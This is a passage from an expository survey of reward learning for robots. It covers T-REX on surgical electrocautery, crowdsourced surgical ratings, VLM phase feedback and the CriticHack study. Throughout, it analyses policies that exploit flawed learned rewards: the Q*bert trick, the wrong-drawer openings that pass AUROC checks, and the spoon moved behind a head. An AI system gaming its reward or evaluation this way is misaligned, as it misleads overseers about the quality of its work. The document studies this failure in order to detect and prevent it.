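The researchers asked 30 people to design rewards for navigation on a grid and 60 to do the same for a simulated robot arm. The arm had to move around a vase and a person, and participants set four weights with sliders. Each participant tried both approaches. On average over the two studies, designing separate rewards took 51.4% less time, and participants rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use. The resulting behavior in new environments also had 69.8% less regret, the true reward lost compared with the best possible behavior.

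The advantage was smaller in follow-up tests on a wider range of grids, where designing separate rewards took 25.7% less time and led to 43.6% less regret. Separate rewards helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five types of terrain. When each contained all five, the two approaches did about equally well, because both required the designer to balance all five types at once. The time saved was clear with five environments but not with three, seven or nine.

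In one of these tests, people finished sooner when the reward was poorly identifiable, meaning that many different rewards produced the desired path, but the reward they chose did worse in new environments. An easy training environment may therefore provide little information about which reward will work elsewhere.

Ratner and colleagues showed participants the path the robot should take, so participants only had to find weights that reproduced it. A real designer also has to know what good behavior looks like and remember the cat. The results show that separate rewards are easier to write and carry over better to new environments, but the study didn't test worst-case planning because the robot planned with the average of the plausible weights.

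### When caution fails

Planning for the worst case protects only against the possibilities included in the program. If the program's range for $c$ is 0 to 1, the worst return of the direct route is 4, which still beats the detour. If the true value of $c$ is 5, the cautious robot passes the cat and earns −4. Without a feature for the cat, the direct route would score highest under every candidate reward, and the robot would have no sign that anything was wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if their program had described terrain only by its color values, probably none of its candidate rewards would have been close to the true one.

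Widening the set of candidates makes the robot more cautious. Suppose an unfamiliar box stands beside the detour, the robot would spend two seconds near it, and each of those seconds might lower the return by 5. The worst return is now −7 for the detour and −4 for the direct route. If the robot can decline the task at the start for a return of 0, it will decline and never deliver the knife. Worst-case planning also makes it avoid unfamiliar things that would be good.

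How timid the robot becomes depends partly on the reference point, the behavior whose reward is set to zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the starting position has the same value under every candidate reward, a very uncertain robot will tend to stay there, which they consider desirable. In their tests, though, the average behavior from training worked best as the reference point. In surgery, waiting can be the most dangerous choice if a vessel is bleeding, so fixing its value at zero would be another mistake in the reward.

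The robot could ask for help instead, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the designer to be essential. The kitchen method shows that a few well-chosen questions can work, but people need to see bad options to reject them. Merker and colleagues ran their user study in simulation because performing arbitrary movements on a real arm is unsafe. Filtering out the unsafe movements would have left only acceptable ones to compare, and reward models trained on such data give too much reward to behavior that people would reject. For an operation, the dangerous option in each comparison would also have to come from a simulator, one that includes the hazard.

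## A surgical cutting robot trained on ranked attempts

A robot can learn from ranked attempts at a task even if all of them are poor, because a reward fitted to the ranking can favor behavior better than any of the attempts. Karimi, Ho and colleagues (2024) tried this on a surgical cutting task in *Reward Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations with Applications in Surgical Electrocautery*. Their robot succeeded in five of seven trials on beef muscle. But they ranked the attempts with a hand-written formula, so the experiment didn't test whether a robot can learn from surgeons' judgments.

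### Finding the point to cut

Electrocautery uses heat from an electric current to cut tissue and seal small blood vessels. A surgeon might use it to separate two layers of tissue, pulling back the upper layer and burning through the attachment points. Karimi and colleagues simplified this task to moving the tool's tip to each attachment point. Their simulator couldn't model cutting, so reaching a point counted as removing it.

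A simulated da Vinci arm had two tasks. In the Sphere Task, which has no tissue, the arm's tip has to reach two balls in either order, and each ball disappears when the tip reaches it. In the Cutting Task, a 20 cm square sheet of tissue is attached to a flat surface at a single point, which can lie anywhere in a 2.5 by 5 cm area. A scripted movement pulls the sheet back, and the robot has to infer the attachment point from the sheet's shape.

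The robot's depth camera records the scene as a point cloud, a set of positions on the visible surfaces. The program keeps 256 of these points, and a neural network called an encoder compresses their 768 coordinates into 256 numbers. To train the encoder, the researchers paired it with a decoder that rebuilds the point cloud from those numbers, and penalized the difference between the original and rebuilt clouds.

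They measured that difference with the Chamfer distance, which adds up the squared distance from each point to the nearest point in the other cloud. This sum can stay small even if the decoder crowds too many points into one part of the tissue, so they also used the earth mover's distance, which pairs each point with a different point in the other cloud. This stage used 10,000 arrangements of the tissue and 71,000 of the balls, and needed no rankings.

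The reward model receives the encoder's 256 numbers and the position of the tool's tip. It doesn't need the exact location of the attachment point.

### Fitting a reward to a ranking

Karimi and colleagues learned the reward with T-REX, a method from *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019). T-REX trains a reward network to give higher-ranked attempts larger total rewards, using the same Bradley-Terry loss as in the backflip case.

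T-REX learns from a fixed set of ranked attempts and uses no further feedback, whereas a person kept comparing new clips while the backflip policy trained. Twelve attempts at a video game give only 66 pairs, so the program cuts thousands of pairs of short clips from them and labels each pair by the ranks of the full attempts. Some of these labels are wrong, because a bad attempt can contain a good moment, but the extra examples let the network learn from very few rankings.

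Suppose three attempts end with the tip 30, 20 and 10 mm from the attachment point, with the closest ranked highest. A policy that copies the best attempt stops at 10 mm. A reward equal to minus the distance fits the ranking, and a policy trained on that reward continues to 0 mm. This is how T-REX can produce a policy better than its demonstrators.

The ranking doesn't guarantee this, though. A reward that peaks at 10 mm would put the three attempts in the same order, and a policy trained on it would stop there. Brown and colleagues suggest that a large number of ranked pairs helps the network find a reward that holds beyond the recordings. They tested this on eight Atari games, using 12 attempts per game from partly trained programs. The table shows six of them.

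| Game | Best ranked attempt | T-REX policy |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |

T-REX beat the best attempt in seven of the eight games and failed completely in Hero. In Pong, the learned reward favored long games that neither side clearly won, similar to the endless rallies in the backflip researchers' Pong experiment. The huge score in Q*bert came from repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that none of the ranked attempts contained. The learned reward matched the real score poorly in that game, so the result was probably partly luck.

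The method also tolerates some mistakes in the ranking. On a simulated hopping robot, it worked well when about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. Online workers who compared the Atari attempts agreed with the true scores on 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still outperformed the demonstrations in five of the eight games.

### Results in simulation

Karimi and colleagues produced imperfect attempts by having a program move the arm through random positions, some of which were attachment points. They recorded 30 attempts at each arrangement, using 30 arrangements of the balls and 60 of the tissue. They drew 14,000 ranked pairs for each task, always comparing two attempts at the same arrangement.

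The policies trained on the learned reward succeeded in close to 80% of attempts at the Sphere Task and 80% at the Cutting Task. Policies trained directly on the formula that had produced the rankings did only slightly better, at 85% and almost 90%.

Karimi and colleagues report improvements of 64.13% and 44.70% over an imitation policy trained on an equal number of expert demonstrations. They don't say whether these are percentage points or relative gains. The imitation policy would have succeeded in about 16% and 35% of attempts if they are percentage points, or about 49% and 55% if they are relative gains.

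The gain is large either way, but the ranking may not account for all of it. The reinforcement learning policy practiced on 450 simulated robots at once, while the imitation policy only copied recordings. Some of the recorded random attempts also reached the attachment points, so the learned reward didn't have to extrapolate as far as it did in the Atari games, and the policy mainly had to learn to go straight to those points.

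The researchers also tried smaller sets of rankings. They needed 6,525 pairs to reach 80% success on the Sphere Task but 815 on the Cutting Task. With 815 pairs, the reward put new pairs of cutting attempts in the right order 76% of the time, which was enough to train a good policy. Contractors in 2017 needed three to five seconds per comparison. At that rate, a person could judge 815 pairs in about an hour.

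### A formula did the ranking

No person ranked any of these attempts. The program added up a reward for every step, using the formula

$$R(x) = \max_{b} \frac{1}{\lVert x - b\rVert^2 + \varepsilon}$$

where $x$ is the position of the tip, $b$ is an attachment point still in the scene and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The attempt with the larger total ranked higher.

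In the Cutting Task, $\varepsilon$ was 0.00001. If distances are in meters, a step at the attachment point earns 100,000, a step 1 cm away about 9,100 and a step 5 cm away about 400. One step at the point is worth about 250 steps at 5 cm, so the ranking mostly reflects how long the tip stayed at the point.

The experiment shows that a reward learned from rankings can capture the objective of a formula that needs exact positions, while working from only a camera's partial view. This is useful because the hand-written suturing rewards depended on positions available only in simulation. In principle, a designer could write such a reward in simulation, rank attempts with it, and use the reward learned from those rankings where exact positions are unavailable.

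It is much weaker evidence about learning from surgeons. The formula always gives the same answer, whereas surgeons disagree with one another and make mistakes. The objective was also simple enough to write in one line, and rankings matter most when nobody can write the objective that simply. A surgeon would probably also consider whether the heat had damaged healthy tissue and how cleanly the layers had separated. The simulator modeled neither the cut nor its heat, so even an expert couldn't have judged either from the recordings.

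Karimi and colleagues used the formula so they could measure how well the learned reward matched a known objective. They leave for future work a study of how well non-experts rank attempts and how much ranking errors matter.

### Seven trials on beef muscle

For the physical test, the researchers mounted an electrocautery tool on a KUKA medical robot arm and attached one piece of beef muscle to another at a single point. They transferred the encoder, the reward and the policy directly from simulation and collected no new rankings, so the reward used on real tissue still came from the distance formula.

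The depth camera recorded the scene once before each trial. The policy generated 200 possible paths of 30 steps each, and the robot followed the one with the highest predicted reward without updating it from the camera. When the tip settled in one place, the robot switched to a scripted side-to-side motion to make the cut.

The robot succeeded in five of seven trials, where success meant reaching the attachment point and cutting through it. With so few trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 96%. In the two failures, the tip stopped just short of the attachment point. The decoder had reconstructed the point clouds poorly both times, probably because real muscle looked different from the simulated tissue, so the policy received an inaccurate description of the scene.

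So the learned policy chose where to cut, and a script did the cutting. The definition of success didn't include burn depth or damage to the surrounding tissue, and the cuts were made in dead muscle, which can't bleed. In 2026, Yee and colleagues performed appendectomies with electrosurgery in live rabbits, a much harder setting, but their policy learned by imitation.

### Who can judge an operation

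People can replace the formula only if they can tell good surgery from bad. Karimi and colleagues write that untrained people can generally do this quickly and accurately from video, citing two works.

In *Crowd-sourced assessment of technical skill* (2015), White, Kowalewski and colleagues filmed 49 surgeons doing two robotic exercises on practice models. For each video, they compared the average score from 30 online workers with the average from three experts. Agreement was high, at 0.84 and 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A 2022 review, *Crowdsourced assessment of surgical skills*, covered 32 articles and found moderate to very strong agreement in most of them, but questionable or no significant agreement in six.

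Later studies of more complex procedures are less encouraging. In *Laypersons versus experienced surgeons in assessing simulated robot-assisted radical prostatectomy*, Olsen, Konge and colleagues (2023) asked 149 volunteers to rate videos of surgeons removing a prostate in a simulator. The volunteers said they would trust the surgeon to operate on them in 49% of the ratings of novices and 52% of the ratings of experienced surgeons. Two specialists could distinguish novices from experienced surgeons, but not from surgeons with intermediate experience. Olsen, who also led the 2022 review, and colleagues suggest that earlier studies used simple exercises and unrealistically large differences in skill.

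Ketel, Klarenbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Crowd-sourced and expert video assessment in minimally invasive esophagectomy*, had experts and online workers rate recordings of eight real operations to remove the esophagus. Agreement between the two groups was poor, at 0.42 for whole operations and 0.18 for individual clips. On a scale from 4 to 20, the experts' scores for the clips ranged from 7.5 to 19.5, while the workers' averages all fell between 12.8 and 15.6. The workers rated 1,984 clips in under two days, whereas nine experts took three and a half months to finish.

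*Measuring to Improve* (Ghani, Miller and colleagues, 2016) provides evidence on the other side from real operations. Surgeons and online workers both rated clips of 12 surgeons removing prostates. The workers' scores again covered a narrower range, which does no harm in a ranking if the order is right. Their scores correlated strongly with the surgeons' (0.78), and the two groups agreed on the order of the weakest performers.

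Untrained people could therefore probably rank attempts at reaching a visible point, which is all the cutting policy had to learn. The evidence is too mixed to rely on them for judging the quality of a dissection. These studies also averaged dozens of ratings per video, and collecting 30 judgments for each of the 815 pairs in the Cutting Task would require more than 24,000. As with the false grasp in the backflip case, more judgments don't correct an error that most people share, such as mistaking fast, confident movement for safe movement.

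Surgeons are better judges, but they have little time. *Evaluating robotic actions*, a study of people watching surgical robots, notes that labeling robot actions adds to physicians' already heavy workload, and proposes reading their brain signals instead. Surgeons also sometimes disagree. In Olsen and colleagues' study, one specialist tended to score videos several points lower than the other. Asking specialists to compare videos instead of scoring them would remove a constant difference in strictness, but not a disagreement about which technique is better.

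Recent work has used surgeons' preferences for simpler decisions, such as where to point the camera. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (2025), a review, describes a system that adapted its camera guidance to the surgeon as it gained experience. Afterwards, operations were shorter and the surgeon adjusted the camera less often. *Expert Consensus on Criteria for the Automated Assessment of Laparoscopic Camera Navigation* (2026) includes a survey of surgeons on the importance of qualities such as a steady image, a level horizon and avoiding collisions. The answers could help a designer choose the terms of a reward, but they aren't comparisons between attempts.

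### Naming the furthest phase

Liuchen and colleagues' storyboard method, phase-and-first-arrival feedback, replaces comparisons with a more detailed judgment from a vision-language model. They published it in September 2026 with SurgPhaseBench, a set of 12 simulated surgical tasks, and trained policies on five of the tasks.

For each task, a person writes an ordered list of phases with a short visual rule for recognizing each one. The list for picking up a needle is clear failure, approach, contact or grasp, lift, and stable success. GPT-5.4 then receives a storyboard of each recorded attempt, with six images in time order and a seventh showing the difference between start and finish. It returns the furthest phase it can verify, the interval in which the robot first reached that phase, and its confidence. The program discards any record that has a confidence below 0.70, no progress, or no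 usable time.

The remaining records add credit to the sparse reward:

$$\tilde{r}_t = r_t + \frac{g_k}{|W|} \quad \text{for every step } t \text{ in } W$$

Here $g_k$ is the total credit for reaching phase $k$, and the window $W$ covers the estimated arrival step and the 10 steps on either side. If the robot first lifted the needle between steps 30 and 34, the estimated arrival is step 32 and the window runs from step 22 to step 42. The credit for a lift is 0.55, so each of the 21 steps gets about 0.026.

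Training also samples recorded steps near the arrival time more often, and the policy copies the recorded actions there more strongly, but only where it estimates that those actions are at least as good as its own. When the robot collects new attempts, it receives only the sparse reward.

The table shows average success over the five tasks with different kinds of feedback.

| Feedback | Average success |
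|---|---|
| Sparse reward only | 12.3% |
| Ratings of whole attempts | 27.9% |
| Pairwise comparisons | 35.0% |
| Image-text similarity, single view | 44.0% |
| Image-text similarity, same views as the new method | 52.1% |
| Phase and first arrival | 75.2% |
| True phases from the simulator | 88.6% |

As the backflip case showed, comparisons don't identify which steps made one attempt better, so the reward model needs many pairs to learn that lifting the needle made the difference. The phase record identifies the lift and its approximate time in a single query. When the reward used the phase but not its arrival time, success at needle picking fell from 86.8% to 56.2%.

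The gap of 40 percentage points probably overstates the disadvantage, because the phase method also changed how the policy reused recorded attempts. In separate experiments with longer training, the researchers gave two other kinds of feedback a matching learning procedure. Image-text similarity then reached 76.0%, compared with 84.8% for phases, and a single score from GPT-5.4 reached 76.8%, compared with 84.2% for phases. The researchers didn't test pairwise comparisons this way, and those might have improved as well. The comparisons also came from a model, so the result doesn't show how well surgeons' comparisons would work.

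GPT-5.4 named exactly the right phase in 33% to 58% of attempts, depending on the task, and came within one phase in 73% to 91%. Its estimate of the arrival time was off by 8 to 25 steps on average, so the credit must sometimes have missed the event altogether. The feedback still helped despite these errors. Judging all 960 attempts cost about $7.20.

The choice of recorded attempts mattered more. In another comparison, policies reached 84.8% with recordings from a robot trained on a hand-written dense reward, 73.3% with recordings from one trained on the sparse reward, and 33.7% with recordings of random movement. The dense reward therefore helps but isn't essential. Random movement almost never lifts a needle, and the model can't assign credit to a phase that no attempt reached.

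The researchers also trained a real robot arm fitted with a da Vinci instrument to pick up a block. After learning from 97 phase records and 100 steps of practice, the robot succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. Scoring each video frame separately led to 11 successes, and spreading the credit evenly over each attempt led to 6. In one practice run, the robot recovered after the block slipped. The task involved no tissue, and a depth camera supplied the block's position. For needle picking and peg transfer on the real robot, they tested only whether the model could judge videos of a person operating the arm.

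People still write the list of phases, decide their order and set the credit for each. None of the phases for the five tasks covers harm. A robot that scratched an organ on its way to the needle would earn the same credit for lifting the needle as one that avoided the organ, unless someone had added a rule against damaging organs.

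## A drawer-opening robot that learned to open the wrong drawer

Liuchen and colleagues' storyboard method needs a list of phases for every task, whereas general robot reward models need only a video and a written instruction. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used one of these general models to train a robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. After training, the robot opened the middle drawer more often, but it also opened the upper one by mistake more often. The two usual checks on a reward model did not detect this problem.

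### Reward models for any task

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) write in *RoboReward* that rewards for real robots usually come from people who label the attempts or from engineers who write and tune a reward by hand. One training run in CriticHack took 5,040 attempts, so labeling them by hand would mean watching a lot of video. A single reward model that works from video could replace both sources and serve many tasks.

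Lee and colleagues built their training data mainly from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of about a million robot demonstrations. Demonstrations show success, so the researchers had to create failures. They kept a video and changed the instruction, so a recording of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also cut videos short before the robot finished. They added recordings from RoboArena, where people had scored real successes and failures, for a total of 45,072 examples, each with a score from 1 (no progress) to 5 (complete).

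They then tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 recordings with scores that people had checked. Their own model, RoboReward-8B, had the lowest average error, at 0.665 points, followed closely by GPT-5 mini at 0.691. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained for robotics, had an error of 0.906. Without the created failures, the error of a smaller version of RoboReward rose from 0.845 to 1.450.

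The researchers also trained a real robot arm with different sources of reward and ran 20 trials per task.

| Source of reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) wanted their model, *Robometer*, to learn from real failures too. A failed attempt is hard to score for progress at each moment, but easy to rank below a successful one. The model estimates progress and the probability of success at every frame, and during training it also learns to pick the better of two recordings. Some pairs contrast a success with a failure. Others contrast recordings of two different tasks under one instruction, or a normal video with one that runs partly backward, so that the robot seems to undo its work. The training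 data contain more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot.

Liang and colleagues used Kendall's tau to test how well Robometer ranks attempts. Tau is 1 for a perfect order and −1 for a reversed one. Robometer scored 0.64 on robots and scenes outside its training data, compared with 0.50 for the better version of RoboReward. Without ties, those scores would mean that Robometer put 82% of pairs in the right order and RoboReward 75%. A version of Robometer trained only to estimate progress scored 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64.

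On a real arm, training with Robometer raised success from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes, while training with RoboReward reached 55%. Liang and colleagues explain that RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot picked up the wrong object. Robometer's training on mismatched instructions should make that mistake less likely, but CriticHack found it in Robometer too.

### Opening the upper drawer

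Luo and colleagues started with a simulated robot that had learned from demonstrations and opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts. The upper drawer was already partly open. They counted an attempt as a wrong-drawer failure if the robot failed the task and pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. This initially happened in 14.1% of attempts.

The robot's reward at the end of each attempt was Robometer's estimate of the probability that the attempt had succeeded. For comparison, the researchers trained other robots on the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened. They evaluated every policy on the same 512 starting conditions and determined the outcomes from the simulator's state, which Robometer never receives.

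| Reward | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer, with its published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True opening of the middle drawer | +13.9 | +1.6 |

All five training runs with Robometer raised both rates, as did three repeat runs. With eight runs for each reward, chance alone would produce a difference this large in wrong-drawer failures only about twice in 10,000 comparisons.

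The published recipe ends an attempt once Robometer's estimated probability of success passes 0.6. In a related experiment, 89% of wrong-drawer failures passed that threshold, compared with only 73% of real successes.

A second set of runs began with a policy that had already trained on learned rewards. The researchers compared the outcomes from each starting condition before and after training. Over five runs, 302 attempts became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures after previously failing in some other way. Only 45 successes became wrong-drawer failures, and 50 wrong-drawer failures became successes. The robot was mostly learning to open a drawer where it had previously achieved very little, and it often opened the wrong one.

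The researchers then ran the policies on a real robot arm, without further training, in 120 trials for each reward.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the true opening | 20.0% | 10.0% |

After training on Robometer, the arm opened the wrong drawer more often than it completed the task. Its wrong-drawer rate was 14 points higher than after training on the true measurement. The size of that gap is uncertain (95% interval about 4 to 25 points), but all three Robometer runs had more of these failures than any run with the true measurement.

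### Why both checks passed

Before training, a designer normally checks whether the reward model can tell successes from failures. A common measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850, which looks good.

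That figure combines two very different ones. Robometer separated successes from other failures at 0.914, but from wrong-drawer failures at only 0.539, barely better than guessing. Only 72 of the 424 failures, or 17%, involved the wrong drawer, so

$$0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 \approx 0.850$$

Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-drawer failure above every success, the overall figure would still have been about 0.76.

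The other check, which compares success before and after training, would not have revealed the problem because success had risen. To notice it, a designer would have had to count each kind of failure separately or train a second robot on the true measurement.

Luo and colleagues also rescored old videos with different instructions. When they changed the instruction to "pick up the cup", nearly all the scores fell to almost zero. With "open the top drawer", videos of the middle drawer opening still scored higher than videos of the top one opening (0.75 versus 0.60). Robometer's scores therefore reflected the kind of task but not which drawer the instruction meant.

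### Which outcomes training makes more common

Robometer gave wrong-drawer failures slightly lower scores than successes on average, 0.61 compared with 0.64. It may seem odd that training made them more common, but a standard result about reinforcement learning explains it. Many algorithms try to earn more reward without moving too far from the starting policy $\pi_0$. They maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

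where the KL divergence measures how far the new policy's behavior is from the old one's, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for that distance. The policy that maximizes this expression gives each trajectory $\tau$ the probability

$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

In other words, it multiplies the old probability of each attempt by a factor that grows with the attempt's score, then rescales everything to add up to 1. If all attempts with outcome $c$ have the score $r_c$, the new share of that outcome is

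$$p_\beta(c) = \frac{p_0(c)\,e^{r_c/\beta}}{\sum_{c'} p_0(c')\,e^{r_{c'}/\beta}} \approx p_0(c)\left[1 + \frac{r_c - \bar r}{\beta}\right]$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score of all attempts before training. The approximation holds when $\beta$ is large, because $e^x$ is close to $1 + x$ for small $x$. Under mild training, an outcome therefore becomes more common whenever its score is above the average. It doesn't have to score higher than success.

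Suppose a robot succeeds in 20% of attempts, opens the wrong drawer in 10% and does nothing useful in the rest. The average score is 0.27.

| Outcome | Score | Before training | Mild training ($\beta = 0.5$) | Strong training ($\beta = 0.02$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.7 | 20% | 40.6% | 99.7% |
| Wrong drawer | 0.6 | 10% | 16.6% | 0.3% |
| Other failure | 0.1 | 70% | 42.8% | 0.0% |

Mild training doubles the success rate but also raises the wrong-drawer rate by two thirds, because both outcomes replace attempts that scored very low. Strong training eliminates wrong-drawer failures in this example. But if opening the wrong drawer scored 0.8 instead of 0.6, strong training would raise the wrong-drawer rate to 98.7% and cut the success rate to 1.3%.

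Real scores vary within each outcome, so strong training favors whichever outcome has the most attempts at the very top. In the runs from the second starting policy, 13 of the 16 attempts that Robometer scored highest were wrong-drawer failures. Luo and colleagues saw the result in a simpler setup, where training could choose only among 24 fixed patterns of random noise that steer the robot's movements. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54. A designer would notice a collapse like that, but the failure is harder to see with milder training because success rises too.

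### Predictions made before training

The rule uses only the starting policy's attempts and their scores, so the researchers could test it in advance. In a second task, the robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so when it stacked the decoy, it did so instead of stacking the right cube. The researchers therefore needed to compare the scores of those two outcomes, rather than compare the decoy's score with the average of all attempts.

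Robometer gave higher scores to cubes stacked from one of the two positions, whichever cube was there. Luo and colleagues predicted that training would increase wrong stacks if an almost identical red decoy was in the favored position, but not if the right cube was. They also tested a mixture of red and blue decoys. Robometer could distinguish the blue decoy from the right cube more easily, and its average scores across both colors favored the right cube's position.

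| Cube in the favored position | Decoy | Prediction for wrong stacks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy | Nearly the same red | Increase | 20% | 69% |
| Right cube | Nearly the same red | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| Decoy | Nearly the same red, or blue | No increase | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions were right. Training on true success removed the wrong stacks in the first arrangement, so the task itself wasn't too hard to learn.

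This gives designers a check to run before training. They run the starting policy, label its attempts, score them with the reward model, and compare the average score of wrong-object failures with the score of whatever those failures would replace. The check needed 120 to 512 labeled attempts. Its prediction was correct in all nine of the paper's main studies, and the researchers made seven of those predictions before training.

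The rule predicts the direction of a change better than its size. For the first set of drawer runs, it predicted that wrong-drawer failures would rise by 7.2 points, and they rose by 10.2. The rule accounts only for changes in how often existing behaviors occur, but training can also create new ones. The check therefore can't detect a failure that the starting policy never produces. Somebody also has to think of a failure in order to label it.

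### Putting the other drawers back

Gentler training would only slow the rise in wrong-drawer failures, because they increased at every stage as the policy moved away from its starting point. Luo and colleagues instead changed the video frames that Robometer scores. After each attempt, a program returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position in the simulator and renders the frames again. If the robot opened the upper drawer, the new frames show that drawer in its original position and the middle drawer still closed.

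The average score of wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while successes still scored 0.61. Training with these scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, about the same as training on the true measurement. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82% and the wrong stacks disappeared. On the real arm, the wrong-drawer rate was 10.8%, compared with 24.2% under the original reward.

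Rendering the frames again without moving anything back didn't help. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any other object moved more than 1 mm, failed because the robot had also nudged another drawer in 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes. Under that rule, successes fell from 88 to 25 out of 512.

The repair needs a simulator that can restore every object, so it can't fix the reward for a robot that learns in the real world. It also hides side effects. If a robot opened the middle drawer and damaged the upper one, the new frames would show the upper drawer intact. For a surgical robot, it would hide an injury to any organ that the instruction didn't name. Soft tissues are also connected, so a simulator may not be able to return one to its original position while leaving its neighbor where the robot moved it.

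Luo and colleagues also trained a small classifier on labeled successes and failures. When they used it as the reward in the second set of drawer runs, it raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-drawer failures. But training it took 384 labeled attempts, and it works only for that task.

### When accuracy predicts success

Lee and colleagues found that robots performed better when trained with more accurate reward models. They took versions of a reward model from different stages of its training, measured each version's errors on unseen recordings from three simulated tasks, and trained policies with each one. The correlation between accuracy and the robots' final success was 0.83. They conclude that accuracy on such recordings is a good guide to a reward model's usefulness.

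This doesn't contradict Luo and colleagues. Their correlation spans models from off-the-shelf to well-trained, and a robot can't learn much from scores that are mostly wrong. They also measured success rate, which rose in the drawer experiments too. Neither the average error nor the success rate shows which kind of failure is becoming more common.

Accuracy can therefore help a designer choose between reward models, but it isn't enough to show that the chosen one is safe to optimize. The designer also needs scores for particular failures. In the simpler setup with 24 noise patterns, wrong-drawer failures tended to increase more later if they had scored further above the average (correlation 0.80). The increase had a correlation of only 0.10 with how well Robometer separated these failures from successes.

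The ordinary success check does catch a reward model that is poor enough. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to put a nut on a peg, using an off-the-shelf vision-language model to judge success. The reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task, because the model often marked it complete too early. The researchers then had a second model rewrite the first model's instructions until it made fewer such mistakes on 3 to 10 demonstrations, which improved training in several tasks. But the only negative examples in those demonstrations are moments before the robot has finished, so the method may not learn to reject a completed action on the wrong object.

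Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*, use a different safeguard for robots that practice in videos generated by a learned model. When an attempt appears to succeed, the program generates it again with different random noise and discards it if the judge labels the second version a failure. This removes successes that were flukes of the video generator. It wouldn't remove an error that the judge makes both times, such as accepting the wrong drawer.

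### Low error and high regret

In general, low average error in a reward model does not guarantee safe training. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that for any average error above zero, however small, there are sets of data on which a reward model can achieve that error and still lead to a policy with high regret, meaning that the policy earns much less true reward than it could.

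A reward model with a low average error can still produce a bad policy, because the error is averaged over the data while training searches for the behavior with the highest score. Suppose good behavior has a true reward of 1, and a dangerous shortcut that appears in one recording out of 1,000 has a true reward of 0. A reward model scores everything else perfectly but gives the shortcut a 2. Its average error is only 0.002, but a policy trained to maximize its scores will take the shortcut every time. If the shortcut appeared in one recording out of a million, the average error would be 0.000002 and the policy would still take the shortcut.

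Fluri and colleagues also proved that a small enough error does guarantee low regret if the data are fixed and cover every possible behavior. In the example, the shortcut can outscore good behavior only if the errors on the two add up to at least 1. If each behavior makes up at least one recording in 1,000, any average error below 0.001 rules that out. But the rarer a behavior is, the smaller the error has to be, and a robot arm can do so many things that most of them will be extremely rare or absent in any dataset. The problem can also remain when training penalizes departures from the starting policy.

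The drawer robot's problem was easier to find than the theorem's worst case. Wrong-drawer failures made up 14% of the starting policy's attempts, so a designer who looked at them separately could see that their scores were too high. By contrast, a rare shortcut might not appear in the test data at all.

### A spoon behind the head

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) describes such a case. A simulated robot had to bring a spoonful of food to a person's mouth. A program compared recorded attempts using the true reward, and the researchers trained a reward model on 52,326 of these comparisons. The model predicted the preferred attempt in 97.6% of new pairs. But a robot trained on it succeeded only 60.3% of the time, compared with 99.0% for one trained on the true reward.

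In most recordings, the spoon approached from the front. The reward model learned to use the signed difference between the spoon's and mouth's positions instead of the distance between them. If positions in front of the mouth count as negative, a spoon 5 cm in front is at −5, one at the mouth is at 0, and one 10 cm behind the mouth is at +10. As long as the spoon stays in front, a higher number always means a shorter distance, so both rules give the same answers. But under the signed rule, the score keeps rising as the spoon moves past the mouth, and the robot learned to move the spoon toward the back of the person's head.

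Causal confusion means that a model relies on something that merely accompanies good behavior in the data. Tien and colleagues found it in two other simulated tasks.

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

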